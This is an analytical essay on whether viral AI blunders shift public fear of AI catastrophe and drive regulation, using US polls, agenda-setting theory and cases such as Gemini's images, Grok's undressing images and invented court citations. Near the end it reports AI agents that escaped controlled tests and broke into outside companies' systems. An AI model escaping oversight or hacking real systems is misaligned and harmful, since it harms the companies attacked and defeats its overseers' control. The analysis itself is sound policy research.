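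In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) describe surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between August and October 2024. Sixty-six per cent of the public and 70 per cent of the experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI. Fifty-six per cent of the public were highly concerned about job losses, but only 25 per cent of the experts were.

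The experts worried about errors as much as anyone, yet only 15 per cent of them were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 51 per cent of the public. Evidently, a group can be very concerned about wrong answers and also enthusiastic about the technology. If that is true of ordinary users as well, a viral mistake could make them warier of chatbots' answers without making them more afraid of AI. These are comparisons between groups, though, and the individuals who worried most about errors may have been the least enthusiastic.

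No newer study appears to compare experts with the public on both errors and catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) asked 272 experts, but no members of the public, to choose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for the years to 2030. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and dangerous capabilities (21.6 per cent).

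Overreliance and unsafe use, the area that seems closest to trusting a chatbot's bad advice, ranked eighth of 24 among the experts' top concerns but 20th for severity. Specialists in each risk rated its severity, while all the experts chose their top concerns. The study suggests that people may give more weight to risks outside their own field because those risks are salient, though the severity scale may also have missed something that experts care about. If salience is the reason, everyday failures can move up even an expert's list of concerns without seeming more harmful.

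*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, found that the wider public worried mainly about jobs, privacy and loss of control, and less often about existential risk. In one of the older American surveys it cites, 34 per cent of people thought high-level AI might be harmful, and 12 per cent feared a catastrophe.

### Whether people who meet more errors worry more

No published survey appears to report a correlation between how many AI errors people encounter and how much they worry about catastrophe. The closest findings concern general opinions of AI or perceived risk from hallucination, and they are mixed.

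Exposure to AI errors is hard to measure. *Over 70% of Chinese University Students Call for AI Improvements* (Wang, Wang and Lin, 2025) reports that 97.4 per cent of 1,461 students had encountered hallucinations. Only about 38 had not, too few for a useful comparison. Yet most AI users in the Carnegie Mellon survey recalled no negative experience with generative AI. The two surveys covered different populations and asked different questions. A student who spots an invented reference and deletes it has encountered a hallucination but may not consider it a bad experience. A useful survey would have to ask how often people see errors, how serious the errors were, and whether people encountered them in their own use or in the news.

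Use would confound any simple comparison. Heavy users have more chances to see errors, and in the Carnegie Mellon survey they also held the most favourable opinions of AI. Li and colleagues cite similar research by Tolsdorf and others, in which frequent users trusted chatbots more and perceived less risk. An invented example shows how this could reverse a result. Suppose a survey covers 500 heavy and 500 light users:

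| | See errors often | Worried about catastrophe | See errors rarely | Worried about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 400 | 30% | 100 | 20% |
| Light users | 100 | 60% | 400 | 50% |
| Everyone | 500 | 36% | 500 | 44% |

Among heavy users, people who often see errors are ten points more worried than people who rarely do, and the same is true among light users. In the whole sample, however, people who often see errors are eight points less worried, because most of them are heavy users, who worry less overall. A newspaper could report from the whole-sample figure that familiarity with AI's mistakes calms people, although the figures for heavy and light users suggest the opposite.

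Exposure through the news could produce the opposite bias. Brauner and colleagues cite research by Lee and others that found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. These people probably also read more about AI's failures. Worry would then rise with the number of failures people had read about, even if the articles didn't cause it.

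Political views could matter in another way if left-leaning readers hear more about feeble AI and right-leaning readers hear more about extinction, as some of the news coverage suggests. Age is a further complication because young Americans were the group most receptive to campaign messages about existential risk. If they also use chatbots more, they would report both more errors and more worry.

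Researchers can adjust for all of these, but adjusting for how often people use AI could hide part of the effect they want to find, because people alarmed by a chatbot's mistakes may stop using it.

Most of the questions needed for a first estimate already exist. The questionnaire in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of chatbot users, covers which behaviours users noticed in the past week, including fabricated information and flattery, and how concerned they are about six everyday risks, from incorrect facts to loss of privacy. It also records how much they think they know about AI. If researchers added a question about catastrophe, they could calculate the missing correlation and adjust it for this self-rated knowledge.

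## Opinion polls from 2023 to 2026

To show whether people became more or less afraid after a blunder, pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, notes that such data on AI are rare and that most surveys cover a single point in time. The few repeated national polls are mostly American, and most ask about AI in general.

### Six questions asked more than once

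Only one of these questions is about catastrophe. YouGov, a British polling company, asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November. The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the later figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

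YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives six readings on whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both track whether people see more harm than good in AI. The newest series, a Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's effect on society, began in March 2026 (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026).

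| Answer | Readings |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025), 45% (August 2025), 46% (April 2026) |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
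| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos, in Lange) | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |

Concern about extinction fell during 2024 and recovered in 2025. YouGov's recent polls cover about 1,100 people and have a margin of error of nearly four points, so a difference between two of them must be about 5.5 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 43 to 36 per cent exceeds that threshold, and the rise from 37 to 43 per cent only just does. The difference between April 2023 and April 2026 is only one point, so Americans were about as concerned about extinction after three years of widely shared chatbot mistakes as they had been at the start.

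In Pew's surveys, by contrast, concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and the week ending 6 August 2023, and has hardly changed since (Pew Research Center, 2026). But between 2023 and 2026 the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30, and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs may explain part of the rise among adults under 30, since 73 per cent of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 per cent in 2024.

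Fear of extinction has also split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Right-leaning outlets seemed to concentrate on extinction and left-leaning ones on AI's incompetence, so if readers had simply absorbed the coverage, conservatives would be the more worried group. A blunder that everyone saw could produce this split only if liberals and conservatives drew different conclusions from it. President Trump's dismissal of the danger is a simpler explanation.

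### Readings before and after a blunder

Economists use event studies to estimate, for instance, what a product recall does to a company's share price. The same method could in principle estimate what a blunder does to public concern:

effect = (reading after − reading before) − change expected anyway

The method works for share prices because markets produce a new price every few seconds. A poll needs readings shortly before and shortly after the blunder, with the same wording and a similar sample. It also needs a period in which nothing else happened that could have changed people's views of AI. Several well-known blunders fall between these readings:

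| Blunder | Readings on either side | Gap | Other events in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's insults, February 2023 | Pew Research Center: 38%, then 52% | 8 months | ChatGPT's rapid spread; an open letter calling for a pause in AI development; the extinction statement |
| Gemini's images, early 2024, and Google's glue advice, May 2024 | YouGov on extinction: 43%, then 36% | 12 months | A presidential election |
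| The same two blunders | Pew Research Center: 52%, then 51% | 12 months | The election campaign |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | YouGov on society: 47%, then 45% | 6 weeks | The release of OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| ChatGPT's "cranberry" miscount, April 2026 | Pew Research Center: 50%, then 52% | 12 months | The Raine family's lawsuit; growing fear of job losses |

The largest rise in these readings came around the time of Bing's insults, and the largest fall came in the year of Gemini's images and the glue advice. This timing is not enough to conclude that blunders either alarm or reassure people. Pew took its December 2022 reading about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and over the next eight months many Americans learned of the product, its mistakes and the experts' warnings at about the same time.

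The fall in concern in 2024 would make sense if a year of jokes about glue had persuaded people that AI was too incompetent to cause human extinction. But two other processes could have lowered concern even without the blunders. Gallup describes attitudes to AI as improving in general over the two years before 2026, which suggests that the public was getting used to the technology. The extinction warnings of spring 2023 had also had time to fade from memory.

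The Grok episode comes closest to a proper test of whether a blunder changes public opinion. In early July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". YouGov had finished one poll on 30 June and began the next, published as YouGov (2025), on 8 August. The share expecting AI to harm society went from 47 to 45 per cent. With sampling error, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 7.5 points to a rise of about 3.5, so a large and lasting rise in pessimism is unlikely. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day before the second poll began, which could have masked a small rise. The question was about harm to society, so the results don't show how the episode affected fear of extinction.

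Even with perfect timing, most of these polls would be too small. The number of people needed in each of two separate polls is roughly

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × *d* × (2.8 / *δ*)²

where *p* is the share who are concerned, *d* allows for the uneven weights that pollsters give their respondents, and *δ* is the change to detect. The 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. With *p* at 0.45, *d* at 1.65 (from the spread of YouGov's weights in April 2026) and a two-point change, each poll needs about 16,000 people. Among YouGov's readings on extinction, only the first was that large. Reinterviewing the same people would be cheaper. If their answers correlated at 0.7 from one poll to the next, about 4,800 would be enough.

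### Trust in AI's answers

Some of the polls also measure trust in AI's answers, which blunders should affect more directly than they affect fear of extinction. In March 2025, 43 per cent of Americans told YouGov they had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information. By June that share had risen to 50 per cent, and concern about extinction had risen by six points. Priming would predict both increases. But other worries also rose that spring, including those about deepfakes, lost creativity and dependence on technology, so people may have become more pessimistic about AI in general. By April 2026 distrust had fallen to 45 per cent, but concern about extinction had not fallen.

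Quinnipiac's polls give more reason to doubt that blunders made people more negative about AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, but trust in the information AI generates hardly changed. About three-quarters of people trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever. Expected job losses look like a better explanation, because the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent.

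YouGov's questions about ability allow a rough check on the two-factor model. In August 2025 and again in spring 2026, YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals at 22 kinds of work in ten years. The average share who expected AI to do better fell from 27 to 23 per cent. If *c*, the perceived chance that AI becomes very capable, also fell, fear of extinction should have fallen too, unless people also thought AI harder to control. Fear of extinction did not fall. However, YouGov changed the format in 2026 by having each person rate a random 15 of the 22 kinds of work. The list also included work such as stand-up comedy, which has little to do with what might make an AI dangerous.

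In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Frequent users presumably saw more mistakes as well. But they were probably also younger, and 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Knowledge may matter too. In the late 2024 poll, 49 per cent of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 per cent overall. Perhaps people who know the technology well are more convinced that it will become powerful.

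### Break-ins, a resignation and calls for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Lange reports that neither company knew at first. Anthropic said in September that it had disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered companies' systems during tests. Breaking into a company's systems takes skill, so few people would have taken these serious incidents as proof that AI was weak.

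Warnings from inside the industry followed. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. President Trump objected, citing competition with China, while members of Congress worked on bills.

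Pollsters responded within days. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17 per cent who called it almost certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University reported that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

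The repeated questions give much less support than these figures do to the view that the incidents and warnings changed opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent saw a negative effect on society, the highest share in the series but only three points above August's. That rise is not statistically significant, because each poll had a margin of error of three points and the difference would have to exceed about four. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share expecting more harm than good in daily life was two points lower than in March.

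Perhaps people judge AI's effect on their daily lives separately from its potential for catastrophe. They already expected harm in daily life, and the September news added little evidence of it. But the reports of agents escaping control and insiders warning of danger were relevant to catastrophe. If that is right, fear of extinction should respond much more to serious incidents and expert warnings than to blunders. The idea of signal value supports this, since a break-in at a real company is better evidence about whether AI can be controlled than a recipe with glue in it.

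But Quinnipiac's summary of its March poll reports no question about human survival, so the 73 per cent cannot be compared with an earlier figure. Concern about survival may have been nearly as high in the spring. In March, 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned about AI in general and 42 per cent were somewhat concerned, compared with 38 and 35 per cent for human survival in September. Many people may have answered both questions out of the same general unease about AI.

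YouGov's polls offer somewhat better evidence that concern is rising, and at least part of the increase is probably real. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September, in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings about the technology.

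Nobody can say how much each event affected public opinion, because the break-ins, the resignation and the calls for a slowdown came within a few months of one another, during an election campaign in which data centres had become an issue. Lange reports that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news about the slowdown calls, but gives no such figure for the break-ins. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. If the break-ins had been the main influence, the second figure might have been higher.

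Some experimental evidence suggests that the expert warnings were a cause. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products.

The timing of the polls also makes the comparison with blunders harder. Pollsters rushed to ask about extinction when it was in the news, so they measured concern when it was likely to be high, often with no earlier reading for comparison. None of the repeated questions about extinction was asked in the weeks just after Google's glue advice. A difference in measured concern between September 2026 and a quieter month may therefore partly reflect when pollsters choose to ask.

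### How wording changes answers

Quinnipiac's poll asked a very different question from an earlier one by The Argument, an American magazine. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that the magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Because the questions differed, Quinnipiac's figure of 73 per cent does not by itself show that fear nearly tripled in four months.

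| Poll, 2026 | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, in Jain | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| *Politico*, in The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

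Someone who puts the chance of extinction at five per cent could answer no to The Argument's poll and yes to Quinnipiac's. Hardly anyone can rule out that a future system "could potentially" be a threat. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to how bad extinction would be or to how troubled someone is, given how likely they think it is. Eighteen per cent of YouGov's sample chose "not sure", while about two per cent of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Excluding the unsure raises YouGov's 45 per cent to 55.

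In the same month as YouGov's first poll, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) tried to replicate it with different questions. It estimated that 22 per cent of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 per cent within ten. YouGov found that month that 46 per cent were concerned about extinction from AI.

Some changes to a poll's design make little difference to its result. YouGov's first poll was criticised for mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the extinction question. Within days, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people that moved the mention to after the question, offered AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that it was impossible. The result was again 46 per cent. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

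In the second poll, YouGov also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57 per cent with no arguments, 61 per cent with the supporters' argument and 60 per cent with both sides' arguments. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect here. But each version went to only about 330 people, so the test could easily have missed an effect of five points. In the first poll, a few days earlier, support had been 69 per cent for the version with the supporters' argument, though different questions came before it.

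Naming a specific danger may raise concern. In the second 2023 poll, 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, yet 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov found a smaller gap in March 2026, when 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, a few points below the figure for AI soon afterwards. People seem to find a specific threat easier to imagine. Asking about blunders before extinction could therefore create some of the priming that a poll is meant to measure.

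### Likely, but not a priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI. About 2 per cent thought extinction was likely and did name it, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen named AI. Rounding makes these fractions imprecise, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made voters only slightly more likely, if at all, to treat it as a political priority.

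Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see an effect on their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care. If they are right, a comic blunder has one advantage over an expert's warning, because it happens in a product people use. But it would draw attention to wrong answers, and voters could want better chatbots without thinking about extinction.

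Asking people whether something is important gets very different answers from asking them to choose. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also wanted to limit environmental harm and grow the economy, but the poll didn't make them choose between these goals. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* but named job losses, including his own, as his main concern.

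Salience would also be easier to track than worry, because so few people name AI that sampling error is smaller. With the same allowance for weights as before, two polls of 3,000 voters could detect a change of about 2.2 points from a starting level of 6 per cent. A magazine or university that asked the question every month would have a baseline before the next viral blunder and the next break-in. Crowding out should also appear in salience before it appears in worry, since the research on other risks found that attention moves more readily than worry.

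## Effects on lawmakers and regulation

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, so most legislators can ignore it without losing their seats. But an AI blunder can lead to a rule without changing public opinion, because staff and lobbyists also raise the subject with legislators. That rule may or may not address catastrophic risk.

### How events reach the policy agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied why officials take up some subjects and leave others alone for years. He described three largely independent processes: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop proposals (often long before anyone wants them), and politics changes, for example when an election brings in a new party. A law is most likely when all three line up, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so advocates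 keep proposals ready and attach them to whatever problem is in the news.

Kingdon thought that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm an existing worry or be one of several similar events. A chatbot's mistake should therefore matter most when a legislator already has a bill. Suppose a state senator has spent two years failing to interest her colleagues in testing chatbots that answer voters' questions. If a chatbot then gives thousands of people the wrong registration deadline, she may finally get a hearing, and the legislature will already have a draft to vote on.

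Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event more strictly, as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. A comic blunder is sudden, and everyone hears about it at once, but blunders are common and comic ones harm hardly anyone. An AI agent's break-in at a real company fits the definition much better because it has an identifiable victim and suggests that worse could follow.

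Birkland also found that events influence policy more when organised groups are ready to use them. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. No group had organised around the danger of AI recommending glue on pizza before Google's search tool did so in 2024.

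Getting an issue onto the policy agenda does not determine the policy that follows. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal government's AI agenda, found that AI ethics advocates had been remarkably successful in drawing attention to social and ethical questions. But policymakers mostly added these questions to a traditional strategy built on economic and geopolitical goals.

### Stories and expert information

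Legislators hear about AI blunders as stories, while warnings about catastrophe usually reach them as expert argument. If legislators respond only to stories, blunders have a large advantage. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff compared stories with expert information in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), a field experiment with a think tank that works on AI. The think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the rest described only the organisation. The emails also stressed either ethical or economic questions. The researchers recorded which offices clicked links to further material and which signed up for and attended an online seminar.

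The stories attracted about as much engagement as the expert information. Schiff and Schiff state the practical lesson in their title, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. The result is mildly encouraging for people worried about catastrophe, because it suggests that an expert's argument can interest a legislator about as much as an anecdote can.

Stories and expert information could still differ somewhat in effect. If a third of the offices received each kind of message, and 5 per cent of those sent expert information clicked on a link (an invented rate), the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of just under two percentage points. It would probably miss the difference if stories drew a quarter more clicks than expert information.

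Clicking on a link also doesn't show that a legislator would support a bill, and an assistant may have been the one who clicked. The researchers ran the experiment in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had seen a chatbot make a mistake. The emails came from an organisation that had chosen its stories to make a point about policy. A viral screenshot doesn't include a policy proposal, so someone else has to supply one.

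### Four blunders and the rules that followed

The four cases below include Google's AI Overviews, which seem to have led to no rule about wrong answers. Looking only at blunders that led to well-known rules would overstate how much blunders influence regulation.

| Blunder | Main official response | Who had to comply | Mention of the blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's invented court cases, 2023 | A fine, then orders from individual judges | Lawyers and litigants in those courts | The fine concerned it directly, while the orders dealt with AI in general |
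| Gemini's historical images, February 2024 | A presidential order, July 2025 | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Described, without Google's name |
| Grok's sexualised images, from late December 2025 | Investigations, and faster action on new offences | X, its AI company xAI, and people who make such images | Officials named Grok, but the offences are general |
| AI Overviews' advice on glue and rocks, May 2024 | None found | Nobody | None |

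#### Invented cases in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge, Kevin Castel, asked for copies. Mata's lawyers then submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented.

In June 2023, Judge Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He faulted them for failing to check the AI's work and for standing by the fake cases after the court questioned them, but he did not object to lawyers using AI. He needed no new rules because existing ones already required lawyers to check what they filed.

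Other judges wrote new rules. At the end of May 2023, days after the story became national news, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked its output. He did so because the systems make things up and because, unlike lawyers, they have sworn no oath and owe no loyalty to a client or the law. The first reason is an inference about ability, while the second is closer to an inference about control, since it concerns what the systems can be trusted to do even when they work well.

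In June 2023 Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade ordered lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI and to certify that they had not revealed confidential information to it. The order went beyond the mistake made by Mata's lawyers, who had not leaked any secrets. Their blunder seems to have made judges think more broadly about AI, although the judges' orders applied only in their own courtrooms.

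The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule, invited comments and decided in June 2024 not to adopt it. The court reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for their filings. Lawyers have continued to submit invented cases, and by the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of court decisions about such filings from around the world. None of these measures concerned catastrophic risk or took up a legislature's time.

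#### Gemini and the order on "woke AI"

In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it drew racially diverse versions of historical groups that were not diverse. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

Seventeen months later, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening section describes an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers. It does not name Google, but readers who had followed the news would recognize the reference. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency cancels a contract because a supplier broke these terms, the supplier may have to pay the cost of shutting the system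 down.

Kingdon's account explains the delay well. The images gave Republicans a vivid example of a problem they already believed in, and their wider campaign against diversity programmes supplied a solution. But the politics had to change first, which happened when Trump won the 2024 election. If he had lost, the images would probably not have led to a federal order.

The order also attributes Gemini's pictures to a political choice by the people who trained it, rather than to Gemini being feeble or out of its maker's control. The two-factor model leaves out this inference. Someone who accepts it may want different people in charge of AI without thinking that AI is any more likely to escape human control.

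There is little sign that the blunder distracted the White House from larger risks. On the day Trump signed the order, his administration also published an AI Action Plan, which called for government evaluation of national security risks from the most advanced models. The two documents share an approach to political bias in federal purchasing. Work on one could still have taken a small staff's time away from the other, but the staff finished both.

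Gemini also prompted a much broader response in India, this time with a text answer about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law. About a week later, on 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry advised platforms to get government permission before offering the public AI models that were unreliable or insufficiently tested. Startups and investors objected, and within two weeks the ministry dropped the demand for permission and asked for warning labels instead. The blunder had briefly led to something like a licensing system, which people worried about AI catastrophe also want.

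Blunders with a political meaning may also make it harder for the parties to cooperate. Gemini's images, for example, gave one party a grievance in a way that invented court cases do not. *How new issues become polarized* (2025), which surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, found that American AI policymaking looked bipartisan at first.

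#### Grok's images of real people

From late December 2025, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly so. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The failure was public and easy to understand, like other consumer blunders, but it harmed the people in the pictures, which makes it closer to a serious incident than the glue advice is.

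Regulators acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In January 2026, Britain's communications regulator (Ofcom), California's attorney general and the European Commission each opened an investigation of X. British ministers quickly brought into force a 2025 law against creating intimate images without consent, and promised to outlaw tools designed to undress people in images. Also in January, the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue.

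Lawmakers already considered sexual deepfakes harmful before the Grok incident. Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) shows it as the only listed AI bill enacted by that December. The incident gave lawmakers a reason to use their recently acquired powers and speed up work on others.

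One British response went further than a ban on undressing tools. The investigation drew attention to a gap in the Online Safety Act, which did not cover every kind of chatbot, and in February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The change still concerns what a chatbot shows its users, so it would do little about a model that breaks into a power company's network.

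#### No rule for AI Overviews

Google's answers about glue and rocks were at least as famous as Mata's invented cases, yet no law or regulation appears to have resulted. Kingdon's and Birkland's work suggests several reasons. Nobody had a bill ready on absurd search results, any victims did not organise, and Google began correcting the errors within days. A legislator who wanted a hearing would have struggled to name anything the government should do that Google was not already doing.

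Regulators did later investigate AI Overviews, but over the treatment of publishers rather than wrong answers. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google was using publishers' work in its AI summaries without paying them properly or letting them refuse. Publishers were losing visitors to the summaries, and they had lawyers and trade associations. The number of organisations that stood to gain from a complaint mattered more than how many people had laughed at the advice to put glue on pizza, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most memorable failure drives regulation.

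### The serious incidents of 2026 and Congress

The response to the summer's break-ins was much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the same week, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could also order such a shutdown.

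Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The bill covers risks that a chatbot's spelling mistakes do not pose. According to *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user and generally excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere.

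*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals in Congress for governing frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Distinctive requirement | Reasons its sponsors gave in public |
|---|---|---|
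| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent audits and incident reports under a single national standard | One of six members quoted cited that week's break-out |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's September letter cited the Hugging Face attack |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Break-ins at other companies, and experts' warnings |
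| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Its sponsor's September essay cited "rogue" agents and experts' warnings |

In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned the break-out. The other five members talked about catastrophic risk, innovation and the need for clear rules. By September, the incident had become central to the argument for action. Trahan and Don Beyer led ten House members, three of them Republicans, in a letter urging House leaders to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) linked the letter to the incident and to warnings from inside AI companies.

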